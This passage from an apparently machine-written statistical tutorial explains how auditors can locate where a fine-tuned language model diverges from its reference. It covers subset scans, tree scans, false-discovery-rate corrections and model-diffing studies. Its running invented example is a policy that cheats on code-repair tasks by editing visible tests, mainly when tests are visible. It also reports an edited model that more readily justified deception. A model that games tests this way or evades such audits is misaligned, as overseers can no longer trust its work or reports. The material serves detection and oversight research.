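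In the records of 6,172 defendants, the scan first found errors related to prior offenses. Defendants with more than five prior offenses were predicted to reoffend at a rate of 60%, but 72% did. For those with none, the predicted rate was 38% and the observed rate was 29%. Zhang and Neill added prior offenses to the predictions and scanned again. The second scan found errors for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% observed) and for a group of women charged with misdemeanors (38% predicted, 21% observed). The company could likewise add the new code fence to the baseline before a second scan.

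The women's group also shows that a scanned region can be hard to interpret. It included only 202 women, all with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 out of 10, a set with no obvious meaning, and its p-value was 0.035. Zhang and Neill found this group even after adding a penalty for complicated regions. The penalty reduced the men's group from four attributes to two and lowered its scan score only from 28.6 to 24.5. In tests on several data sets, they also held out half the data. Predictions for the groups they found erred in the same direction on the held-out half, but by less. An auditor should expect the same shrinkage when testing a cluster on fresh prompts.

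In simulations, the bias scan did best when the error spanned several related combinations of attributes. It detected the error about 60% of the time in those cases, compared with about 25% for a standard regression method. The regression did better when the error was concentrated in a single combination of two or three attributes, so testing each combination directly may work better than a subset scan if a policy cheats only in one narrow setting.

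### When a combination is only the sum of its parts

A region can stand out because two attributes each raise divergence separately. Suppose flags appear on 2% of ordinary responses, visible tests add 4 percentage points and an agent template adds 3. If combining them has no extra effect, prompts with both will have flags on 9% of responses, the highest rate of all. The scan would correctly identify this region, but an auditor might wrongly conclude that the combination itself changes the policy's behavior.

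*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this mistake can be in audits of language models. The researchers created 10,000 personas with six identity attributes, such as religion and caste, and asked models to answer a questionnaire about each persona. Many audits report a combination of two identities if its answers are further from the average than those for either identity alone. To test this rule, the researchers built 150 data sets that kept the effect of each identity but had no interactions between identities. They compared the results with shuffled data in which identity had no effect. The rule falsely reported an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations per data set, and at least one in every data set.

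The better method predicts each combination by adding up the separate effects, and tests how far the answers depart from that sum. It falsely reported 0.09 combinations per data set and found 84% of the planted interactions, while the usual rule found 32%, even with a corrected test. Across 13 open models, the better method marked 3.0% of combinations and the usual rule marked 7.1%. Shuffling the attribute labels of prompts would test whether any attribute matters. But to test whether a template and a visible test work together, the company has to keep their separate effects in the null hypothesis.

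A conditional bias scan isolates one attribute in a different way. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, compare each subgroup of a protected class with the matching subgroup outside it, such as Black women with women who aren't Black. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the outcome to compare and what to hold constant, for example wrong predictions among people who did not reoffend.
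2. Estimate what each member's outcome would be outside the protected class, giving more weight to outsiders who resemble its members.
3. Scan the other attributes for the subgroup whose outcomes depart most from those estimates.
4. Test the highest score by permutation.

For the company, prompts with visible tests would replace the protected class. Suppose the baseline predicts flags on 6% of responses to repair tasks, and the policy's actual flag rate is 6% when the tests are visible and 1% when they are hidden. An ordinary bias scan for excess flags would find nothing, but a conditional scan would detect that flags are six times as common when the tests are visible. Unlike anyone studying people, the company can write every task in both forms, so it doesn't have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

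### Fine-tuning as a treatment

A scan for treatment effects comes closest to comparing a policy with its reference. In *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018) look for the group of people that a treatment affects most. They rank each treated person's outcome against those of untreated people with the same profile (combination of attributes), which gives an empirical p-value. They then search for a region with more low p-values than expected by chance, using the Berk–Jones score or a similar score and the same alternation over attributes.

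In this analogy, fine-tuning is the treatment and the reference model is the control. Both models can answer every prompt, so differences between the prompts can't explain the result. But the outcome has to be measurable for each model separately, such as whether its response edits the tests or how long the response is. Divergence from the reference can't be the outcome, because the reference's divergence from itself is always zero. To scan for divergence, the company would need harmless fine-tunes as the control group. The policy also comes from a single training run, so the scan can't show that the same training recipe would produce the same behavior again, however many responses the company collects.

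Comparing responses within each profile avoids Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a real difference. Suppose the harmless models' responses are flagged 20% of the time on hard tasks and 2% on easy ones, while the new policy's are flagged 25% and 4% of the time. If the company tested the harmless models mostly on hard tasks (80%) and the new policy mostly on easy ones (80%), the overall rates would be 16.4% for the harmless models and 8.2% for the new policy. The policy would seem to diverge half as often as the harmless models, although it diverges more often on both kinds of task.

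The method also compares whole distributions instead of averages, which helps if a policy behaves normally in most responses and very differently in a few. In simulations, it detected subtle effects more often than three methods based on decision trees. McFowland and colleagues applied it to a Tennessee class-size experiment that began in 1985 and involved about 11,600 students. In most earlier work, researchers had considered teacher's aides ineffective in regular-size classes. The scan identified a group of students whom the aides may have affected, but this hypothesis would need a separate test.

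The paper gives conditions under which the scan finds exactly the affected region. For the simpler of its two scores, the strongest effect in the region must be less than twice the weakest, and the weakest must be at least twice the largest apparent effect elsewhere. Cheating could easily violate the first condition. Suppose p-values below 0.05 make up 45% of 100 responses to repair tasks in Python and 15% of 100 in Java. Both shares are well above the expected 5%, but the Berk–Jones score is 68.8 for Python alone and 64.8 for the two together, so the scan reports only Python. An auditor who then retrained the model only on Python tasks would leave the Java problem in place.

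The paper also calculates that when the treatment does nothing and each profile has many responses, a search that can combine profiles freely will still find a score of about 0.2 per profile. The company's attributes define 400 profiles, so the score would be about 81. Regions built from attribute values are less likely to reach such a high score by chance.

### Trees of templates

Some categories form a hierarchy. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) introduced a scan for them and used it to look for occupations linked to deaths from silicosis, a lung disease. Researchers now use the method, called TreeScan, mainly to monitor drugs and vaccines. As *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data Using the Gamma Poisson Shrinker* explains, it cuts the tree of diagnoses at many points and tests whether the diagnoses on each resulting branch are unusually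 common. A branch can be as small as paralytic ileus, a bowel condition, or as large as all diseases of the digestive system. TreeScan adjusts its p-values for the number of cuts.

Templates fit this structure well. A family of templates contains individual templates, and each template has variants that differ in small details such as the separator between its parts. In this invented tree, harmless fine-tunes average 4 flags for each variant:

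| Family | Template | Flags with line-break separator | Flags with double-bar separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | File editing | 9 | 8 |
| Agent | Command line | 8 | 7 |
| Chat | With system message | 5 | 4 |
| Chat | Without system message | 3 | 4 |

The expectation-based score is 2.3 for the highest-scoring single variant, 3.8 for the file-editing template, 6.2 for the agent family and 3.5 for all eight variants together. The scan therefore reports the agent family, even though no single variant stands out much. If one agent variant had 12 flags and the others had 4 each, that variant would score 5.2 and its family only 1.7. The cause would then more likely be in that variant's own text, perhaps its separator, than in anything to do with agents.

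A tree with eight variants has only 15 possible branches, counting the whole tree, while eight unrelated values have 255 possible sets, so the highest score expected by chance is lower for the tree. But the scan can't find a pattern spread across separate branches, such as a change in the model's behavior whenever the separator is a double bar, unless the auditor arranges the tree by separator.

*Safety signal identification for COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccination using tree-based scan statistics* (2023) looked for more than 60,000 possible adverse events after 352,509 Moderna and 979,189 Pfizer-BioNTech doses. It scanned the diagnosis tree and the timing of diagnoses together over 56 days of follow-up, with a significance threshold of 0.01. A condition could count only if its diagnoses were concentrated in part of that period.

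No cluster reached the threshold for Moderna. For Pfizer-BioNTech, the scan found a cluster of unspecified adverse effects on days 1 to 3, as in other vaccine studies, and clusters of influenza (days 35 to 56), cough (days 44 to 55) and COVID-19 (days 52 to 56). The three respiratory clusters had p-values of 0.0004 or less, but the vaccine probably hadn't caused them, because the end of the follow-up overlapped with the spread of respiratory viruses. Correcting for thousands of tests protects against chance findings, but not against another cause that coincides with the one being studied. A template scan could go wrong in the same way if the company ran its new policy with a different system prompt from the one it used for the harmless models.

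Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 44 studies of the method, most of them on drugs or vaccines. They cite simulations in which small samples produced too many false alarms because some outcomes had an expected count of zero. Rare templates could cause the same problem, since a small set of harmless fine-tunes may never produce a flag on them. Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, tested three versions of the scan on two large trials. One version compares two groups directly, as an auditor would compare two models, instead of comparing different days for the same person.

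### Scanning activations for false statements

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* used a subset scan to test whether the activations of two older models, BERT and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, differ between true and false statements. The reference data were true sentences such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya." Each test set had 800 sentences, 10% of them false.

The researchers computed a p-value for each test sentence at every unit in a layer by ranking the unit's activation among its activations for true sentences. The scan then alternated between choosing sentences and choosing units to find a group of sentences with unusual activations in the same units. It scored each group with Higher Criticism, which measures the excess of low p-values in standard deviations. Activations could be unusually high or low, so one version scanned each direction separately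 and combined the sentences it found. The researchers used the true and false labels only to check the results.

For comparison, they trained a classifier on 1,739 false sentences and a similar number of true ones, on topics other than cities. The table shows the averages for the version that combined the two directions:

| Model and layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Share of sentences reported |
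|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | Scan | 0.09 | 0.61 | 69% |
| BERT, layer 10 | Trained classifier | 0.10 | 0.73 | 74% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Scan | 0.45 | 0.61 | 13% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Trained classifier | 0.33 | 0.74 | 23% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Scan | 0.69 | 0.42 | 8% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Trained classifier | 0.27 | 0.75 | 28% |

On BERT, neither method did better than picking sentences at random, which would give a precision of 0.10. On OPT, the scan reported fewer sentences and was right more often, without having seen any false examples. But another version of the scan, which looked for extreme values in either direction at once and combined its top three results, had a precision of only about 0.15 on the same layers. The precision of 0.69 also varied widely between test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Without labels, an auditor couldn't have known which version or layer to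 trust.

Because the scan varied the text and not the model, an unusual activation on a false sentence doesn't show that fine-tuning put it there.

The two-way search could still be useful. The company could divide each response into parts, such as the opening, the reasoning, the code and the final answer, and give each part a p-value by ranking its divergence against that of harmless fine-tunes on the same prompt. The table would have prompts as rows and parts of the response as columns. A scan could look for a set of prompts that diverge unusually in the same parts. The new code fence would probably show up in the code column for nearly every prompt, while cheating might appear in the reasoning column only for the hard tasks with visible tests.

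## How should many located differences be corrected for chance findings?

A scan's p-value tests whether there is any cluster, and it already accounts for the whole search. Auditors often end up with a list instead, such as one p-value for each of 100 prompt groups, or 40 descriptions of how the policy seems to differ from its reference. Deciding which of these differences are real requires a separate correction.

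### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests. Without a correction, it grows quickly with the number of tests. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, this rate is about 64%.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If $R$ is the number of reported findings and $F$ the number of false ones among them, then

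$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

which counts the share as zero when there are no findings. This is an average over many audits, so a single list can do much better or worse.

The two rates agree when no difference is real. Wang (2022) points out in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* that every finding is then false, so the share of false findings is 100% whenever anything is reported. The FDR therefore equals the probability of reporting anything. A procedure that holds the FDR at 5% also has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a model with no real differences.

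When some differences are real, the choice of which error rate to control depends on how much harm a false finding would do. If the company in the invented example will cancel a release because of any one finding, it should control the family-wise error rate. If engineers will read the responses behind each finding before anyone acts, controlling the FDR makes more sense. With an FDR of 10% and 30 findings, they would spend time on about three false ones, but they would miss fewer real problems than if they controlled the family-wise error rate.

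### Ten p-values

Suppose the company tests its ten prompt groups separately. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, and the rest are 0.2 or more. The Bonferroni correction, which controls the family-wise error rate, holds every p-value to 0.05/10, or 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR with a threshold that rises with rank. For $K$ tests and a target of $\alpha$, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value satisfies

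$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{K}\,\alpha,$$

and reports the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.2 or more | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Bonferroni keeps two groups and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the group with the largest p-value that meets its own threshold, along with every group that has a smaller p-value, even one that misses its own threshold. If the third p-value were 0.016 instead of 0.012, it would miss its threshold of 0.015, but the company would still report all four groups because the fourth p-value is below its threshold of 0.020.

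The rising threshold means that obvious differences in some groups make false findings more likely in the others. Suppose the new code fence causes an obvious difference in 60 of 100 groups, and the other 40 have none. The 60 tiny p-values raise the threshold for the next smallest to 61/100 × 0.05, or about 0.03. If the tests are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 40 unchanged groups will have a p-value below that. The FDR over the whole list is only 2%, but every finding that isn't about the fence is false. If the company had tested the 40 groups alone, the chance of any finding would have been 5%. It should therefore remove known formatting changes first or test them as a separate family, and it should define the families before looking at the p-values.

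### When the tests depend on one another

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are related. Wang proves that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate (FDR) in two cases. If the p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent, uniform between 0 and 1, and independent of the other p-values, the FDR is exactly $\alpha K_0/K$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $K_0$ of the $K$ hypotheses are true nulls. With six true nulls out of ten and a target of 5%, the FDR is 3%.

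The other case is positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, this means that a higher p-value for one true null never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. Formally, take any true null $k$ and any set $A$ of p-value lists such that raising p-values in a list never takes it out of $A$. The probability that the full list lies in $A$, given $P_k \le x$, must not fall as $x$ rises. Under PRDS, the FDR is at most $\alpha K_0/K$.

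Prompt groups that share responses will often have p-values that rise and fall together, which is consistent with this condition but doesn't prove that it holds. The ten groups in the scan example fit the condition less well because the simulation fixed the total at 60 flags. More flags in one group therefore left fewer for the others, which is negative dependence.

When the p-values can depend on each other in any way, the FDR can be higher by a factor of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. This factor is about 2.9 for ten tests and nearly 15 for the 1.4 million regions in the company's prompt scan. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction divides the target by this factor. In the example, the first threshold falls to 0.0017 and the second to 0.0034, so only the group with a p-value of 0.001 passes. Bonferroni also allows any dependence, gives a stronger guarantee, and kept two groups, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli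 correction isn't worth using when there are only a few strong findings.

### Testing on fresh prompts

All these corrections assume that each p-value is valid. A p-value isn't valid if the hypothesis is tested on the same data that suggested it. This was the problem in the cancer investigations, and also when the WISER researchers tested intervals they had picked for their high scores.

A simple remedy is to search for differences in one part of the data and test them on another. If an analyst compares many features of the responses but tests only the best one on fresh prompts, that test can use the 5% level without correction. Testing ten features requires a correction for ten tests. Splitting the data leaves less for each stage, so the search may miss weak differences or the test may fail to confirm them. The data should be split by prompt, because responses to the same prompt tend to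 resemble each other, and if they fall on both sides of the split, the test partly repeats the search.

### Descriptions that survive a blind test

Pope and colleagues built this split into a full audit of pairs of models. It works as follows:

1. Group related prompts. Persona, a set of statements about character and values, already has 135 categories. The researchers used clustering to form 50 groups from BOLD, which contains openings of Wikipedia sentences, and 15 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
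2. Have both models answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings, and split each group's prompts into two parts.
3. Show GPT-5 about 20 responses from each model, all from the first part, and ask how they differ in content more than in style or formatting.
4. Give this description to a second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, along with one response from the other part. Without knowing which model wrote the response, Qwen scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the first model. Repeat this with 80 to 400 responses.
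5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 to the p-values from each prompt set.

A one-sided Mann–Whitney test compares the ranks of the two models' scores. The corresponding effect size is the AUC, the probability that a random response from the first model scores higher than one from the second. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. To pass the strictest threshold for 135 tests, a description needs an AUC of about 0.72 with 80 responses and 0.60 with 400.

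To test whether the method finds known differences, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They used prompts from the other 35 categories, so a persona interested in music had to show up in answers to questions about other topics, such as gun rights. They ran each persona four times. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed. At least one description in every run identified the persona, according to a judge model that agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

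Nearly all the descriptions passed, but only 65% of the groups led to a description that identified the persona. The null hypothesis is that the description doesn't help Qwen tell the models apart. A description can help and still miss the main change or get details wrong. Controlling the FDR limits the share of useless descriptions, but not the share of inaccurate ones.

Recovery also varied by persona, from 88% of groups for the persona that wants to influence the world to 10% for the one that opposes LGBTQ rights. The researchers suspect that the model was reluctant to play the second persona, which would have left little to detect.

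They then studied three real changes to Llama models. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs:

| Change to the model | Persona (135 groups) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed on topic, worked step by step and more often identified itself as an AI. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently, though the training did not directly target this.

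The edited model is a better example of a hidden side effect. Its yes/no answers on Persona changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. But in free text it turned questions into questionnaires, drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and more readily justified deception. One of the ten edits had changed the answer to a question about where someone had lived to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter left blanks, gave vague answers and made more factual errors on BOLD, although none of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter.

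The zero in the bottom row is the check for false alarms. Unlearning a series of novels shouldn't change a model's stated values, and no description passed on Persona in any of the three runs. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a method that raised a false alarm in 30% of runs would still have about a one-in-three chance of raising none in three runs. The researchers are also assuming that Persona prompts don't reveal the real difference between the two models. A cleaner check would compare a model with an exact copy of itself, because every description that passed would be false.

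The count also depends on the judge. With Gemini in place of Qwen, the average number of passing descriptions per prompt set fell from 29.3 to 14.0 for the edited model and from 3.3 to 0.3 for the unlearning model. All three judges tested ranked the three changes in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the counts.

Rare cheating would be hard to find this way. Suppose the policy edits the tests in 5% of its responses, the reference never does, and a perfect judge gives all other responses the same score. The AUC would be only 0.525, while the weakest descriptions that passed in the three case studies had AUCs of about 0.57. Pope and colleagues warn that an audit of typical responses may miss rare failures. A scan for divergence, or a direct count of edited tests, would work better for rare cheating.

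### Searches that react to their own results

A single split works if the auditor tests each candidate once and then stops. In many searches, though, the auditor drops leads that give dull results, rewords promising ones, and stops when something turns up. If the auditor tests one false lead on up to ten fresh batches of prompts and reports it as soon as any batch reaches the 5% level, the chance of a false finding is about 40%. Reusing the held-out prompts creates a further problem, because the second wording of a hypothesis depends on how the first one did on the same prompts.

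In one step of their method, Pope and colleagues tell GPT-5 which themes have been covered as descriptions accumulate, so that it looks for something new. They decide which descriptions count so far using SAFFRON, an online method that treats the permitted error as a budget and sets each threshold from earlier results only.

E-values offer a more flexible solution. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payoff from a bet of 1 against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payoff is evidence against the null. The probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20 under the null, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

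Suppose harmless fine-tunes produce flags on at most 6% of responses to repair tasks, and the company bets in advance that the new policy's rate is 18%. Each flagged response multiplies the e-value by 0.18/0.06, or 3, and each unflagged one by 0.82/0.94, or about 0.87. At a true rate of 6%, the multiplier averages 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × 0.87, or 1. After 100 responses, the e-value is about 5,300 with 18 flags, 3.2 with 12, and 0.002 with 6. The scan's likelihood ratio isn't an e-value, because the scan estimates both rates from the same data it scores.

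Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, explain why this helps when evidence arrives in stages. An e-value of 3 is modest, but it can be multiplied by the next e-value if that one averages at most 1 under the null, whatever the first result was. Two batches with 12 flags each would give a product of about 10. The company can stop whenever it likes because the product remains a valid e-value. A p-value of 0.1 from a first batch is much harder to reuse in this way.

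Some e-values also remain valid under any dependence in the data. For example, if the null hypothesis is that each of several non-negative quantities has a mean of at most $\mu$, their observed average divided by $\mu$ is an e-value. Token divergence is never negative, so this works for a passage chosen in advance. If harmless fine-tunes average at most 0.01 nats at each token and the policy averages 0.05 over the passage, the e-value is 5. An e-value of 20 would require an average of 0.2 nats, so this test could detect only very large changes.

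### The e-BH rule

The e-BH procedure of Wang and Ramdas is the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg. It ranks the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

and reports the top $k$ hypotheses. For ten tests at 0.05, the first thresholds are 200, 100, 67 and 50. With e-values of 5,300, 90, 70 and seven small ones, the company would report three findings, since the third passes even though the second misses its own threshold.

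The rule controls the FDR under any dependence, and Wang gives a short proof. Every reported hypothesis has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so the $1/R$ that a false finding adds to the share of false findings is at most $\alpha/K$ times its e-value. The e-value of a true null averages at most 1, so summing over the $K_0$ true nulls and taking averages gives an FDR of at most $\alpha K_0/K$. No step depends on how the e-values are related. The bound also uses only the sum of the averages, so one true null's e-value may average more than 1 if others average correspondingly less. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) uses this weaker requirement to define relaxed e-values.

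The cost is power. A p-value can be converted into an e-value with the formula $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.001 becomes only 15.8. Here is how the ten p-values from before fare:

| Method | Controls | Dependence allowed | Groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | Any | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | FDR | Independence or PRDS | 4 |
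| Benjamini–Yekutieli | FDR | Any | 1 |
| e-BH on converted p-values | FDR | Any | 0 |

No other choice of $\kappa$ would recover any of the ten. Wang and Ramdas advise against expecting e-BH to beat Benjamini–Hochberg when the only e-values available are converted p-values. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that even with other e-values, e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it discards real findings unnecessarily. The paper proposes a method meant to recover some of them while keeping the FDR guarantee.

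### How often automated searches are wrong

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested these ideas on searches run by language models. The searches looked for patterns in single models, such as which recipes a model makes longer in French than in English, or when an image generator favors orange cats. The paper tested five existing search strategies. The simplest is to ask the model to describe its own behavior. The most adaptive uses an investigator agent that logs every response and uses the log to plan further queries.

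The true set of such patterns is unknown, so the researchers retested each reported one with 100 fresh queries. A false finding's new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false findings should have p-values above 0.5. Doubling the number of findings with p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates how many are false.

Without correction, the strategies had FDRs of about 40% to 95%, averaged over all tasks. The rate also varied a lot within a strategy. One strategy, which invents difficult test cases, had an FDR of 8% on the recipe task when Claude ran the search and 83% when Gemini did. An auditor who asks a language model how a policy has changed should therefore treat the answer as a list of guesses.

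The researchers then split each strategy's query budget evenly between searching and testing. They converted the resulting p-values into e-values and applied e-BH with a target of 10%. FDRs fell sharply, but the strategies lost 36% of their true discoveries on average. Some of that loss presumably comes from the smaller search budget and some from e-BH itself. On the image tasks, eight of the 15 combinations of strategy and task still had estimated FDRs above the target, the highest being 29%. The researchers suggest that some hypotheses may have been worded too loosely to test properly, a problem that no correction can fix.

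### What DISCO recovers

e-BH loses power partly because the number of hypotheses must be fixed in advance. In the recipe task, the budget was 900 queries in batches of 30, which allows at most 30 hypotheses. If the search tests only ten, each threshold is still three times as high as it would be if the number had been fixed at ten.

The proof fails if the threshold is based on the number of leads examined so far, because the search can stop when a lead passes by chance. Suppose every lead is false and the search stops at the first one that passes the current threshold. With a target of 10%, the first lead needs an e-value of 10, which it can reach with a probability of up to 10%. The second needs 20, with a probability of up to 5%, and so on. Over ten independent leads, the chance of a false finding can reach 26%.

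DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, restricts the search enough to make the actual number usable:

1. Choose a hypothesis, either a new one or one that the search has already tried.
2. Send a batch of fresh queries to the model and test the hypothesis on the responses.
3. Convert the p-value and multiply it into the hypothesis's running e-value.
4. Freeze the hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or it has had three batches.
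5. When the budget runs out, apply e-BH with the number of hypotheses actually tested, at an adjusted target.

While choosing hypotheses, the search sees only which broad range each e-value is in. It never sees the exact values or the model's responses, so the exact e-value of a false lead can't influence how many hypotheses the search goes on to test. The guarantee also requires p-values with a known distribution under the null, and a model whose response depends only on the current query. Before a run, the bound is

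$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \alpha E_A + \bar{K} P_H,$$

where $E_A$ is the largest average e-value of a false lead that stays below the cap, over the permitted numbers of batches. $P_H$ is the probability that a false lead reaches the cap, and $\bar{K}$ is the most hypotheses the budget allows. The experiments used a bound computed after each run, which is often tighter but has a small chance of failing, about 3% on average.

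The table compares average results per run. "Fixed-count e-BH" is a similar adaptive search that sets its thresholds for the maximum number of hypotheses. The last method reports any lead whose e-value reaches 10.

| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, uncorrected | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
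| Fixed-count e-BH | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Report at 10, no FDR guarantee | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than fixed-count e-BH, and more than the uncorrected investigator agent. The gain didn't hold on a task about completing symmetrical images, where both adaptive e-BH methods found about one pattern per run. The simple rule of reporting at 10 also did well here, but it exceeded its target in simulations with few real patterns.

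The DISCO figures average two versions of the method. The restricted version hides the model's responses from the search, while the other gives the search exact e-values and summaries of the model's failures but has a weaker guarantee. On the text tasks, the restricted version made 8.9 true discoveries and the other made 5.3, so hiding the responses did not reduce the number of true discoveries. The same models wrote the queries for both the searches and the retests, so a pattern confirmed by the retests may not hold for prompts from another source.

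To use DISCO on a fine-tuned policy, an auditor would have to restate each hypothesis as a comparison, for example that flags on repair tasks are more common than in harmless fine-tunes. A fixed policy meets the requirement that responses depend only on the current query. The requirement to know the distribution under the null is harder to meet, because that distribution depends on the harmless rate. In the betting example, suppose harmless fine-tunes produce flags on 12% of repair tasks instead of the assumed 6%. A harmless policy's e-value would roughly triple with every hundred responses and typically pass 20 within 300. Collecting more data would only make the false finding look stronger.

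## When is a reported cluster false, or drawn in the wrong place?

Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a wrong null hypothesis, such as the mistaken harmless rate in the betting example. A real cluster can also have the wrong borders, leading engineers to read the wrong tokens or retrain the model on the wrong prompts.

### Why "no difference" is the wrong null hypothesis

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which shifts almost every probability at least slightly. An auditor can compute the divergence at a given prefix directly from the two models' outputs, without sampling, so even a value of 0.0001 nats is a real difference unless it comes from rounding error. No test is therefore needed to reject the hypothesis that the models agree everywhere.

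A test on sampled text would also eventually reject that hypothesis, even when the difference between the models is too small to matter. Each token the policy generates adds its KL divergence, on average, to the log likelihood ratio between the two models. At 0.0001 nats per token, the expected log ratio reaches 3 after thirty responses of 1,000 tokens. A log ratio of 3 means the text is about 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

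Two other null hypotheses are more useful. One is that divergence is no higher in a region than in the rest of the data. Testing it requires only the policy and its reference, and Kulldorff's statistic does so. The other is that divergence is no higher in a region than harmless fine-tunes show in the same region. Their divergence, measured place by place, is the benign fine-tune baseline. In this invented example, the numbers are average JS divergences:

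| Place | Policy | Rest of the policy's text | Harmless fine-tunes, same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the response | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Code fence | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| First sentence about a failing test | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All three places stand out from the rest of the text, the fence most of all, but only the sentence about the failing test stands out in a comparison with harmless fine-tunes. The comparison with harmless fine-tunes is closer to what the company wants to know, but it requires extra training runs and some assurance that they are harmless. The company could repeat its own recipe with the test files locked, so that the models learn the new fence but can't earn a reward by editing tests. If some of these models learn another way to cheat, that cheating becomes part of the baseline and gets harder to detect.

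### Tokens and responses are not separate observations

The test needs a model of how divergence varies by chance under any null hypothesis, and most scans assume that observations are independent. But the tokens of a response share a topic, a plan and most of their prefix, so high divergence at one token may make high divergence at nearby tokens more likely.

Suppose each standardized score has a correlation of $\rho$ with the next score, $\rho^2$ with the one after that, and so on. If the scores were independent, the interval score $T_{j,k}$ would have a standard deviation of 1. With this correlation, its standard deviation in long intervals approaches

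$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, that is about 1.73. If the scores are normal, a long interval then exceeds 3.2 about 3% of the time instead of 0.07%.

Shuffling the tokens hides this problem because it breaks up the runs of high scores. The shuffled responses show what chance would do to independent tokens, and the real response, which keeps its runs, looks unusual by comparison. Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues (2015), in *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies*, proved that a shuffled interval scan can detect nearly everything that a scan with a known null distribution can. If the scores are replaced with their ranks, the signal in normal data has to be only about 1.023 times as strong, provided the affected interval isn't too short. But both results assume that the observations are independent and have the same distribution when nothing is wrong. Tokens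 in a response probably violate both assumptions, since ordinary divergence comes in runs and is higher at openings.

Responses to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Suppose the company has ten prompts in each of its ten groups and samples ten responses to each prompt. Six prompts happen to use an unusual phrase, and all ten responses to each one are flagged, for a total of 60 flags. Two of the six prompts are in the same group, which therefore has at least 20 flags. If the company randomly assigns each of the 60 flags to a group independently, some group gets 20 or more only about once in 130,000 tries. But if it shuffles whole prompts between groups, along with their responses, at least two of the six land in the same group about 82% of the time, so the apparent cluster is an ordinary coincidence.

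What the auditor should shuffle or resample depends on the claim:

| Claim | Unit to keep whole |
|---|---|
| This response has an unusual run of tokens | The response |
| This policy diverges more on some kinds of prompt than on others | The prompt, with all its responses |
| This policy diverges more than harmless training would produce | The model, with all its prompts and responses |

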